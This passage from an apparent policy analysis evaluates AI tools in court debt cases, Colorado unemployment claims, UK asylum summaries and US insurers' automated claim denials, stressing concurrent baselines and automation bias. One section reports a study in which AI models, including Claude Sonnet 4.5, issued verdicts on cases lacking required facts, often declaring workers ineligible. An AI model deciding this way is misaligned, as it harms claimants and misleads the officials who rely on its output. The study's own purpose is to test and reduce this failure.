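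Worledge and colleagues planned a year-long study with the Los Angeles court as their next step. In August 2026, Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law’s Rhode Center and Legal Design Lab Win Grant* announced up to three years of funding to test the Default Assistant and other tools in real court settings. The funder's project page, Stanford Impact Labs' *Fortifying Families through Digital Access to Justice*, describes the assistant as already in a pilot, in which it flags legal errors for staff attorneys and doesn't replace them. Neither page gives results. Since February 2026, the same court has also been testing a tool from the company Learned Hand that drafts orders and research memos. According to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026), the company says it tests for accuracy and bias but had not published the results by May.

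Courts can run much larger trials than the one with law students. A randomised trial of AI assistance in Pakistan covered 1,559 judges, roughly half of the country's trial judges, according to The Decoder. For the Los Angeles study, the number of defective files will matter more than the number of reviewers. If 4% of requests should be refused outright, a sample needs about 2,500 files to include 100 such requests, and someone must carefully review every file without the assistant to identify them. At the law students' pace of 14 minutes a case, three independent readings of each file would take about 1,800 hours.

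## Unemployment claims in Colorado with AI-drafted questions

An unemployment claim often arrives without most of the evidence needed to decide it, unlike a debt file in a court case. The adjudicator, the state employee who decides the claim, must first find out what happened, mainly by sending questions to the worker and the former employer. Colorado's labour department and researchers at Stanford University built software to help write those questions and tested it in a randomised trial. All the adjudicators who used it called it useful, but it produced no measurable gain in speed or quality.

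### Why a claim takes weeks

American unemployment insurance pays people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own. A worker files a claim explaining why the job ended, and the state asks the employer for its account. The adjudicator then generally checks whether the worker earned enough in the relevant period and whether the reason for leaving qualifies (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation as Due Process*). Undisputed layoffs are simple to decide, but claims from workers who quit are harder because the law accepts only some reasons for quitting.

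*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a worker who quit within a week of a pay cut from $35 an hour to $25. The adjudicator has to know whether the worker objected and whether the cut was unreasonable, which depends partly on whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's. If neither side mentioned these things, she has to ask.

Section 8-74-102 of the Colorado Revised Statutes gives the employer seven days to respond to a new claim. If the information is not clearly adequate, the adjudicator must promptly seek the rest, and anyone she asks by mail has another seven days to reply. If everyone uses the full time, she must wait 21 days to decide a claim that needs two rounds of mailed questions. The federal standard for Colorado is to make 87% of first payments within 21 days.

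Colorado has often fallen far short of that standard. In December 2022 it processed only about 35% of new claims within three weeks, the lowest share of any state, according to CPR News (2023). The department partly blamed a state law that required staff to review every job the worker had left in the past 18 months, often three or more per claim. It has also blamed slow replies from workers and employers, according to KRDO's *State still behind in processing unemployment benefits affecting hundreds of Coloradans*. Gulf Today's *Coloradans face delays in getting unemployment benefits* (2025) reports that the state has 80 staff who process claims and had more than 150,000 new claims in 2024, or about 36 a week for each staff member.

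### One model for topics, another for questions

*Introducing Artificial Intelligence Adjudicator Assistance (AIAA)* (Zeichner, Perez and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project was originally planned as software that would sort claims by whether they needed more fact-finding. After watching adjudicators at work, the researchers decided that writing the questions was more tedious than sorting the claims. Many adjudicators kept their own questions in a spreadsheet, then copied and reworded them to fit each claim.

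Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe the finished tool in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. One language model reads the claim and the employer's response and suggests topics to follow up on, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks from these topics and can add instructions. A second model then drafts the questions, which she can reword, delete or add to. She can also decide that the claim needs no questions.

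Both models are small versions of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, because the claims data could not leave the department's secure system. The team trained the drafting model on 46,000 examples of questions written by the department's most experienced adjudicators, whose wording a larger model had tidied. Open models have improved a lot since then, so a newer version's drafts would probably need less editing.

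The trial tested only how adjudicators prepared a case. It did not test whether they decided it correctly, or how long the decision took.

### Eight adjudicators and 200 old claims

Eight adjudicators each worked through ten past claims a week, one week with the tool and one week without it, in random order. This crossover design compares each adjudicator with themselves. Adjudicators differ so much that a trial comparing two separate groups would have needed many more of them.

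The 200 claims all began with a worker quitting, and none of the eight adjudicators had handled them before. Four adjudicators prepared each claim, two with the tool and two without. The trial collected 788 drafts instead of the planned 800 because one adjudicator was promoted partway through and didn't finish.

Six of the department's quality-assurance staff and senior managers then compared the drafts in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them. They made 1,598 comparisons, judging which draft would be better to send to a real recipient. Besides the two kinds of draft from the trial, they saw the questions the department had actually sent when the claim was live, and drafts the software wrote with no human editing.

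Expert preference is a sensible measure of a questionnaire, but it is not the same as accuracy. Nobody answered these questions because the claims were old, so the trial can't show whether better questions would have drawn out the missing facts, avoided another round or changed the decision. The crossover design could also hide part of the tool's benefit, because an adjudicator who remembered its suggestions from one week would write better unaided drafts the next.

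### Four seconds

Adjudicators with the tool took four seconds less per claim on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.8). The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly half a minute either way, so the tool may still save a small amount of time. It seems to have sped up some claims that were already quick. On complicated claims, adjudicators used the time they saved on drafting to edit the tool's drafts.

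Even saving half a minute would make little difference to a worker who is waiting for weeks, but avoiding a round of questions could save up to seven days. The tool might do this by helping adjudicators ask everything at once. With its help, the average questionnaire grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3 (p = 0.002). The extra questions are useful only if they bring out something that matters, and otherwise they add paperwork for the worker. The quality staff had no clear preference between aided and unaided drafts (p = 0.37 across 750 comparisons), so there is no sign that the longer questionnaires were better on average.

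Adjudicators followed up on 87% of claims both with and without the tool, so it did not lead them to send questions when none were needed.

### What a weaker evaluation would have reported

All eight adjudicators called the Colorado tool very or somewhat useful, six said they would use it regularly, and five rated its questions very good or excellent.

The survey's more specific questions gave a more accurate picture. Only half of the eight adjudicators thought the tool saved them time, and all of them thought it was important to edit the drafts. A general question about usefulness probably also measures whether the work felt easier, which matters to staff but doesn't speed up decisions on claims. Magesh and colleagues cite a trial in which programmers with AI help wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

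The tool also passed the other common test, a comparison with past performance. The quality staff preferred its unedited drafts to the historical questionnaires in 54% of comparisons and preferred the historical questionnaires in 31%. With only this result, a department could have announced that the AI outperformed its staff.

| Drafts compared | Comparisons | Preference of the quality staff |
|---|---|---|
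| Adjudicator with the tool, adjudicator without it | 750 | No clear preference (p = 0.37) |
| Software alone, historical questionnaire | 90 | Software 54%, historical 31%, equal 14% (p = 0.1) |
| Adjudicator without the tool, historical questionnaire | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, historical 26% (p = 0.001) |
| Adjudicator with the tool, software alone | 202 | Adjudicator with the tool (p < 0.001) |

The third row explains the contradiction. Adjudicators in the trial who had no AI beat the historical questionnaires by 30 percentage points, while the software beat those questionnaires by 23. The historical questionnaires were easy to beat, so the software's gain over them is not evidence that AI is needed.

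Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The eight adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, since the department did not choose them at random. They had no backlog, and the trial's software put all the relevant information on one screen. They also knew that researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful (a Hawthorne effect). The trial can't separate these explanations. A fourth may be that an adjudicator with a live case can send a short questionnaire first and ask for more later, which the comparison would count against her.

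The paper overstates two of its findings. It says the software "significantly outperformed" the historical questionnaires, but the p-value was 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. It also suggests that the software alone performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, but the quality staff preferred the unaided adjudicators' drafts to the software's.

### Past work or work done at the same time

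An agency that compares AI with its own past work is also comparing different working conditions. The historical claims in this trial date from January 2022 onwards, and Colorado was the slowest state in the country at the end of that year. Quality also falls when agencies are overloaded. Ho and colleagues report that more than 80% of state decisions passed the federal quality audit before the pandemic, and fewer than 60% did soon after it began. An agency that introduced almost any software at the worst point of that decline would have seen its figures improve as the backlog cleared.

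The solution is a concurrent baseline, a group doing the same work at the same time without the software. The Colorado trial and the experiment with law students on debt judgments both had one. Without that group, the Colorado results would have seemed to show that the software caused an improvement that adjudicators also made without the software.

A department that can't hire more people or give them more time may reasonably ask whether the software's drafts are better than what workers receive now. In the historical comparison, they probably were. Magesh and colleagues argue that the tool might therefore help most during a surge, when a department has to rely on new staff. But the trial did not include a surge. Hurried adjudicators might gain more from a ready-made draft than the unhurried ones in the trial did, or they might send it without reading it properly.

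The best test would randomly assign live claims to adjudicators with and without the tool during normal work, then count the rounds of questions, the days to a decision and the appeals. Magesh and colleagues list these outcomes as topics for future research. There is no sign yet that Colorado relies on the tool to speed up payments. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment's *SMART Act Hearing* (2026), a presentation to state legislators, sets a goal of making 87% of first payments within three weeks by June 2026 and does not list the tool among its strategies.

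Publicity about the project has been less careful than the research. The project won a national award in 2026, which Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool* attributes to the team's commitment to evaluation. But *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, an article by Arnold Ventures, one of the project's funders, refers to "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions". The trial did not measure whether the tool made decisions faster.

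### Claims from other states

Other states have adopted similar tools on weaker evidence. In Utah, Novatio Solutions supplied software that questions workers when they file and summarises their answers for adjudicators. Novatio promises faster adjudication in its press release, *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), but gives no measurements. The Utah official quoted there says only that the project could reduce follow-up calls.

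Wisconsin went further and let software release some payments. Ho and colleagues describe a model, built with Google, that scored held claims by how likely they were to deserve approval. The model helped clear a backlog of 770,000 claims, and a state official said it had made no mistakes. State auditors later projected weekly error rates between 5.5% and 26.8%. The state had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether staff would have done better.

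Ho and colleagues also describe software in Connecticut that prepared food-benefit renewals for staff. The average time to a decision rose after the state introduced it, and officials thought that poorly trained staff had mistrusted the software and repeated its checks. Time to a decision also depends on how fast applicants reply, so the software may not have caused all of the increase.

### Two adjudicators who improved

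Some adjudicators in Colorado may have benefited from the tool in a way the average result doesn't show. After the trial, the researchers grouped the adjudicators by how often they said in a survey that the tool had helped them spot topics they would have missed. Two said "often", and five said "sometimes" or "rarely".

The two adjudicators who said "often" asked 1.1 more questions per claim with the tool, and the quality staff strongly preferred their aided drafts to their unaided ones (p < 0.001 across 96 comparisons). Their unaided drafts had been clearly worse than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool. If that happened across a department, the outcome of a worker's claim would depend less on which adjudicator handled it, which would be fairer even if average quality stayed the same.

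This result comes from only two people, though. The many comparisons make it fairly certain that these two wrote better drafts with the tool, but they are weak evidence about anyone else. The blind ratings make the improvement credible, but they can't show who would improve next time, because the researchers formed the groups from what adjudicators said after using the tool. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool helps less experienced staff. However, they did not divide the group by experience, and they describe all eight adjudicators as relatively experienced.

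### Edited drafts and missing questions

The researchers also measured how much adjudicators relied on the software by comparing the final questionnaire with the first draft. Adjudicators sent the draft unchanged 22% of the time, replaced it almost entirely 1% of the time, and edited it in the remaining cases, about three in four. The quality staff clearly preferred the edited drafts to the software's originals.

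Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. The adjudicators did more than approve whatever the software wrote. But a test of automation bias needs drafts known to be wrong, and the trial had none. Some of the 22% may have been good drafts that needed no changes, and others may have been poor drafts that the adjudicator didn't read closely.

Adjudicators' editing is also weak evidence that they notice what the software leaves out. Suppose a worker mentions in passing that the warehouse was understaffed, and the software doesn't suggest safety as a topic. An adjudicator could reword all four of the software's questions and still never ask about safety, which might have been a valid reason to quit. The researchers could check for this in their existing data, since each claim has two aided and two unaided drafts. If unaided adjudicators often asked about a topic the software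 had missed and aided ones rarely did, that would suggest automation bias. Similar average quality does not rule out this bias, just as a net gain in breast screening does not.

### Software that decides too soon

Unlike software that drafts questions, software that recommends a verdict may lead to a decision too early. Afane and colleagues, from the same Stanford group, tested this with Colorado's training materials. They wrote 250 questions about unemployment law, and in 56% of them they left out at least one fact needed for an answer. The correct response to those was that the case needed more information.

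Four AI systems, all with access to the relevant law and the department's guidance, were right on 84% to 90% of the complete cases. On the incomplete cases they averaged only 15%, because they usually gave a verdict anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most extreme, declaring the worker ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

When the models were told to hold off on a decision if facts were missing, GPT 5.2's score rose from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones, so part of the change came from the model deciding less often overall. Splitting the job into steps worked better. One step lists the facts the law requires, another checks each against the case, and a third reviews that check. The software gives a verdict only if nothing essential is missing. This version scored 89% on both kinds of case.

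An adjudicator should find a list of missing facts easier to use than a confident verdict of "ineligible," which gives her no reason to check whether anything is missing. The test did not examine this, because no adjudicators took part. The researchers also created the incomplete cases by deleting facts from complete ones, while real claims are more often vague or contradictory.

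## Asylum cases in the United Kingdom with AI summaries

Unlike Colorado's adjudicators, who often have too few facts, asylum officials in Britain often have too many pages to read. Officials called decision-makers at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, interview the applicant about the persecution he fears, compare his account with official notes on conditions in his country, and write a decision on whether to grant protection. The interview transcript alone can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

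Tuckett (2026), the chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* that many asylum decision-makers work under pressure. In his office's survey in the summer of 2025, 84% of decision-makers believed that senior managers put quantity first. About 42% of decision-makers left each year, typically after 11 months in the job.

The Home Office introduced two tools to save decision-makers time. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a language model to write a short summary of the interview transcript. Asylum Policy Search is a chat assistant that finds and summarises the country notes relevant to a question. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies the model behind both as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither tool recommends whether to grant asylum, and the Home Office requires decision-makers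 to read all the evidence themselves.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested each tool in two decision-making units, with a comparison group that worked without it.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2024) | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Comparison group | 15 in each phase | 30 |
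| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |

Users of the AI summaries saved 23 minutes, or 32%, per transcript, which implies that they spent about 49 minutes on each and the comparison group about 72. Decision-makers using the search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

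Participants logged their own cases, and the Home Office warns that all its methods relied on self-reporting. People who know they are testing a time-saving tool may underestimate how long they took. The Home Office also chose the units because they were available, and the evaluation does not mention random assignment or give margins of error. In the inspector's survey, taken shortly after every unit had received the search tool, only 40% of the decision-makers who had used AI tools agreed that the tools had made them more productive, and 28% disagreed. Some had used other AI tools, so the survey does not directly test the 37-minute figure.

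Even if the 23-minute figure is accurate, it is unclear how users saved the time. Illingworth (2026) argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the time saved is time not spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. This is mostly right, but the explanation may be less worrying. Some users said the summary refreshed their memory of a case, so they may still have read the full transcript once and used the summary instead of rereading it. The pilot did not record how much of the transcript anyone read.

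### How the pilots measured quality

Reviewers scored a sample of decisions from both groups on Calibre, the Home Office's internal quality system. A similar proportion passed in each group, and no reviewer blamed a failure on the summaries. The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed decisions.

The evaluation doesn't give the sample size, but it was probably too small to support that conclusion. In the year to March 2025, which includes the pilots, Tuckett found that only 51% of routinely sampled decisions were satisfactory. Even if reviewers had scored all 429 cases in the summary pilot, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points either way, so a fall from 51% to 42% could have been statistically indistinguishable from no change. About 7% of decisions got the lowest score, for a probably wrong outcome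 or a serious failing on matters such as safeguarding. For that rate, the margin would have been about six points, nearly as large as the rate itself.

The scoring is also unreliable. When senior caseworkers checked the specialists who assess decisions, they rated the specialists' performance satisfactory in only 28% of cases that year and 38% in the year to October 2025. If the specialists often score decisions wrongly, the two groups will look more alike than they are.

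### The summaries that nobody used

Technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker could see it. They removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. If the 334 logged cases are those whose summaries passed, the specialists removed about 33 summaries.

Removing nearly all the faulty summaries was the right way to treat real applicants, but a test of automation bias needs cases where the software is wrong. The pilot therefore could not show how decision-makers handle a bad summary, and it is unsurprising that reviewers traced no errors to the tool. The 23 minutes also leave out the time the specialists spent checking.

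The Home Office could have used the removed summaries to test how often a faulty summary causes decision-makers to miss information. After those cases had closed, it could have assigned them to decision-makers who had never seen them, giving half the transcript with the faulty summary and the other half the transcript alone. The harm done by the summaries would be the difference in how often the two groups noticed what the summary had left out.

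### Why users cannot report their own automation bias

Instead, the Home Office asked users whether they relied on the tools too much. None of the 11 people interviewed about the summaries felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. They also thought it could not have, because it does not replace any stage of the process. Ten interviews about the search tool gave a similar impression.

Suppose an applicant says on page 38 of his interview that the police came looking for him at his parents' house after he fled, but the AI summary leaves this out. The decision-maker reads the summary, skims page 38 and refuses the claim because she sees no sign that the authorities still want him. If asked whether the summary influenced her, she will honestly say no, because she doesn't know that she missed anything. This is true of every omission error, since a reviewer who had noticed the missing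 fact would not have made the error.

Factual errors in a summary are hardly easier to report. If the summary gives the wrong year for an arrest, the applicant's story may seem to contradict his written statement, and the caseworker may start to doubt him. She will remember spotting the contradiction herself. To answer the interviewer correctly, she would have to know what she would have concluded without the summary, which only a baseline of decisions made without summaries can show.

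She also has a reason to deny relying on the summaries, because admitting it would come close to admitting that she did not read all the evidence. Under the rules, a summary replaces no stage of the process, but it can still influence the decision, because reading it first can affect what a person looks for in the transcript. The summaries cut reading time by a third, which is hard to explain if they didn't change how people read.

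### Six doubtful users and no page references

The evaluation's figures on confidence come from very few people. After the first phase, 26 of the 60 users answered a survey, and six of them (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. Twenty of the 26 said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 thought it gave them the right amount of information. Only six users replied after the second phase, and the Home Office left their answers out.

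The tool got 9% of cases wrong, so it was healthy that 23% of users were not fully confident in it, though critics cite that figure as a warning. Doubtful readers are more likely to check. Fully confident users are a greater worry, unless they knew that specialists had already screened what they were reading.

Some interviewees also said the summaries were hard to check and saved little time because they didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. Reviewers may have to search 50 pages to confirm one sentence. The recommendations in the Los Angeles court study included citations, which largely avoids this problem. The designers of the Home Office pilot had left references out to keep the tool simple, and the Home Office said it could revisit this. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) wrongly attributes the complaint about missing references to the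 search tool, whose users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries.

### The roll-out

The search tool reached every unit by July 2025. In November 2025 the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that the Home Office planned a full roll-out of the summaries in the new year, according to *Asylum* (2025), a copy of parliamentary questions and answers on the website Parallel Parliament. The summaries went live on 27 April 2026.

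The evaluation had recommended fixing the tools' known limitations first. In his answers that spring, Norris did not mention adding references to the transcript. On 20 April, a week before the launch, an MP asked him about error rates, and he gave the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% but no newer ones (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

Another MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. The reply, which Parallel Parliament also reproduces, does not mention anyone checking summaries before use. It cites as safeguards the duty to read all the evidence and routine quality checks on whether the decision-maker considered every document. The Home Office was still working out how to evaluate the summaries and collect feedback on them, using the search tool as a model. That tool had an inbox for reporting errors, and experts tested it regularly.

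The pilot tested summaries that a specialist had already approved, but caseworkers now seem to get them unscreened. The pilot's results on quality and confidence may therefore not apply to current use.

### Checks on the live summaries

The first figures from live use came out through freedom of information requests. Illingworth reports that Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 45 of them (22%). Failed or flagged summaries go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. Counting only those 30 gives a failure rate of 15% of the 203, with a margin of error from about 10% to 20%.

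*Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a report on the Electronic Immigration Network's news site, quotes the campaigners' conclusion that both rates are significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. The 22% clearly is, but the 15% is borderline. The two checks also applied different standards. In the pilot, a summary could fail for missing information. In the live checks, it fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly on factual consistency. Experts also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a bad score there can't fail it. The live figures may therefore understate omissions, which are the errors users are least able to notice.

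Open Rights Group also objects that the experts checked only 0.3% of summaries. That estimate assumes about 70,000 summaries in four months, which seems too many, since fewer than 50,000 cases were awaiting a first decision by the previous November. Even if the figure is right, a random sample of 203 is enough to estimate a rough error rate, whatever the total. But such a sample can't protect applicants, because nearly all the faulty summaries go to caseworkers unchecked.

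Caseworkers sent the inbox only seven reports in four months, which is very few if 15% of summaries were faulty. Either few of them noticed the faults or few bothered to report them. The Home Office could find out which by checking whether the decisions in cases with faulty summaries dealt with the facts that the summaries got wrong or left out.

Tuckett found that the search tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied". In August 2026, Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that expert testing of the tool had stopped.

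### The legal challenge and the Home Office's reply

EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports the reasoning of the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, who concluded in March 2026, in an opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, that parts of the Home Office's use of AI were likely to be unlawful. Both tools write new text, so they can leave out facts that the law requires a decision-maker to consider. A refusal that overlooks such a fact, or relies on a mistake in the summary, may be open to challenge. The barristers also argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants about the AI and show them its output. It currently does neither, although applicants are best placed to notice what their summaries left out.

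This opinion was written for one side and is not a court ruling. The Home Office has not changed its position on the main point. It told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and can't use the tools in isolation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

The dispute depends largely on whether decision-makers read the whole transcript. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) objects that nobody requires them to compare the summary with the source. Anyone who reads the full transcript carefully should notice most discrepancies without such a rule. But the Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025, and 86% of the decision-makers in the inspector's survey disagreed that targets were at the right level. Decision-makers are likely to start skipping the required full reading in cases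 where the summary looks complete.

The critics have weaker evidence for their claim that the tools have failed to speed up decisions. Open Rights Group found that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. But the number of people waiting for a first decision had halved in the year to June, which left fewer cases to decide, and possibly harder ones. Like Colorado's comparison with its old questionnaires, Open Rights Group's comparison has no group working without the tool at the same time.

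Outside scrutiny has been limited. In June 2026 the information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could withhold details of the pilot evaluation. The chief inspector has since asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing his topics for next year, and the Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations of the roll-out. These evaluations may soon be out of date too, because OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January. A newer model will probably write better summaries, but the Home Office would have to measure its error rate again.

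## Insurance and veterans' claims sorted by software

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, much as British caseworkers must read all the evidence in an asylum claim even when they have an AI summary. Journalists and patients' lawyers have accused two of the largest insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, of having doctors sign rejections without reviewing the claims. The evidence comes from leaked documents, court filings and government audits, so it is much weaker than evidence from a controlled trial.

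In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 survey of large insurers in which 44% used AI to decide claims and 37% used it for prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs before treatment. They add that there is little concrete evidence of how well the tools work.

### Cigna's list of approved pairs

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", uses a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that justify each one. When a claim arrives, software checks its procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. If they don't match, the claim joins a batch that goes to a medical director, a doctor the insurer employs to review claims, who signs the denials. ProPublica described the system in March 2023 in an investigation with The Capitol Forum, based on internal records and interviews with former Cigna staff.

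The list made it worthwhile for Cigna to reject small claims. Cigna had paid many of them because processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 it considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list. It added the test after a company presentation estimated that doing so would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

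According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor said denying 50 claims took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It says that PxDx speeds up payment for routine services, that the review happens after treatment and so doesn't deny anyone care, and that most patients pay nothing extra when it rejects a claim. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They said medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

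In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). It had earlier said that the process "is not powered by AI or an algorithm" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Cigna is probably right about AI, since comparing two codes with a list needs no machine learning. Its denial that PxDx is an algorithm is harder to accept, because an algorithm is any fixed procedure for getting from an input to a result. The label matters little for the accuracy of the review. PxDx is pre-sorting either way, because software picks out the claims and proposes a verdict before a doctor sees them.

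### What a doctor can add in a second

Suppose the software wrongly rejects 2% of 300,000 claims and the company's doctors sign every denial. They approve 6,000 wrong denials, or 60,000 if the software wrongly rejects 20%. In both cases the company's records show that its doctors agreed with the software every time, so the review neither corrects the errors nor reveals how many there are.

Tiredness hardly matters at this speed. A fresh doctor can't read a medical file in 1.2 seconds any more than an exhausted one can.

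More time would not be enough either. According to Cigna, the doctor sees the two codes and the policy, which the software has already compared. She can confirm that the codes don't match, but unless she opens the patient's file, she can't discover that the patient's doctor chose the wrong code or that something in the patient's history justified the test. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even the patient's sex. A second reader improves accuracy only if she can notice something the first one missed, and the Cigna doctor has almost no information beyond what the software compared.

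Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped to create the system, defends it on cost. He told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and would not be efficient. He is right, since at the four minutes that court attorneys in Los Angeles spend on a debt file, the 300,000 claims would take 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for two months. He could also argue that a doctor has nothing to judge if the policy plainly excludes a test for a given diagnosis. But Cigna wrote to patients that their tests were not medically necessary, which is a clinical judgement, and an insurer that thinks no such judgement is needed could tell patients that instead.

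Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. Because such a scorecard counts decisions and not mistakes, stopping to open a file can only lower a doctor's count.

### A prediction of when the patient should leave

UnitedHealth's tool, nH Predict, performs a harder task than matching codes. Many older patients need weeks of care in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth runs plans under Medicare Advantage, the privately managed version of public insurance for older Americans, and its subsidiary naviHealth manages this care. The software compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long the patient will stay in the facility, how much they will recover and what help they will need at home.

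The lawsuit's lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026), a newsletter article by a critic of the insurers. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the prediction in place of doctors' judgement.

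UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow the patients. They can approve more care but can't refuse it. A coordinator who can't tell whether care is still necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who decides using Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan discharges and to help choose when to review each case.

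Even on this account, the tool can influence denials. The doctor may judge each case independently, but the prediction helps determine when she receives it. A patient reviewed on day 17 can lose coverage that day, while a patient reviewed on day 25 probably keeps it until then. UnitedHealth replies that the coordinator uses her own clinical judgement to set the schedule.

A coordinator's freedom to depart from the predicted stay depends on her targets. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If a coordinator has 50 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, the total is 850 days and the 1% margin is 8.5 days. One patient who needs ten extra days would put her over the target unless others left early. If the target applied to each patient separately,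 the margin would be about four hours.

A target like this would do harm even if the predictions were right on average, because some patients recover more slowly than others who looked just like them. It also makes the records unreliable evidence of the tool's accuracy, because the predictions will look accurate if staff make the stays match them.

UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to a Senate investigation cited in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) on which documents the company must hand over. But UnitedHealth changed the contractor and the software together, so the increase could have come from either. The comparison also lacks a concurrent baseline like the one in the Colorado trial.

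### Where the lawsuits stand

Both cases are still far from a verdict, and neither is likely to establish how often the software was wrong, because the surviving legal claims are mainly about who made the decisions.

In the Cigna case, six patients sued in California in 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits. It let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and broken California's law on unfair business practices. Hilton quotes the judge, Dale Drozd, rejecting Cigna's view that its plans allowed an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage, Drozd had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, including the 1.2-second figure.

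He also found that three of the six had no standing to complain about PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer testified that their denials had not gone through the system and they offered no evidence to the contrary. Patients evidently can't always tell whether software was involved in a denial.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million members. Under the parties' proposed schedule, Cigna has until January 2027 to respond. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

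In the UnitedHealth case, a judge ruled in February 2025 that federal Medicare law overrode most of the claims. The two that survived are based on the company's contract with its members, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The insurer says its medical directors do make them, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

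The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, and on how it has evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. Those records should show whether the 1% target existed and how strictly managers enforced it. But the company can withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, which outsiders would need to test its accuracy.

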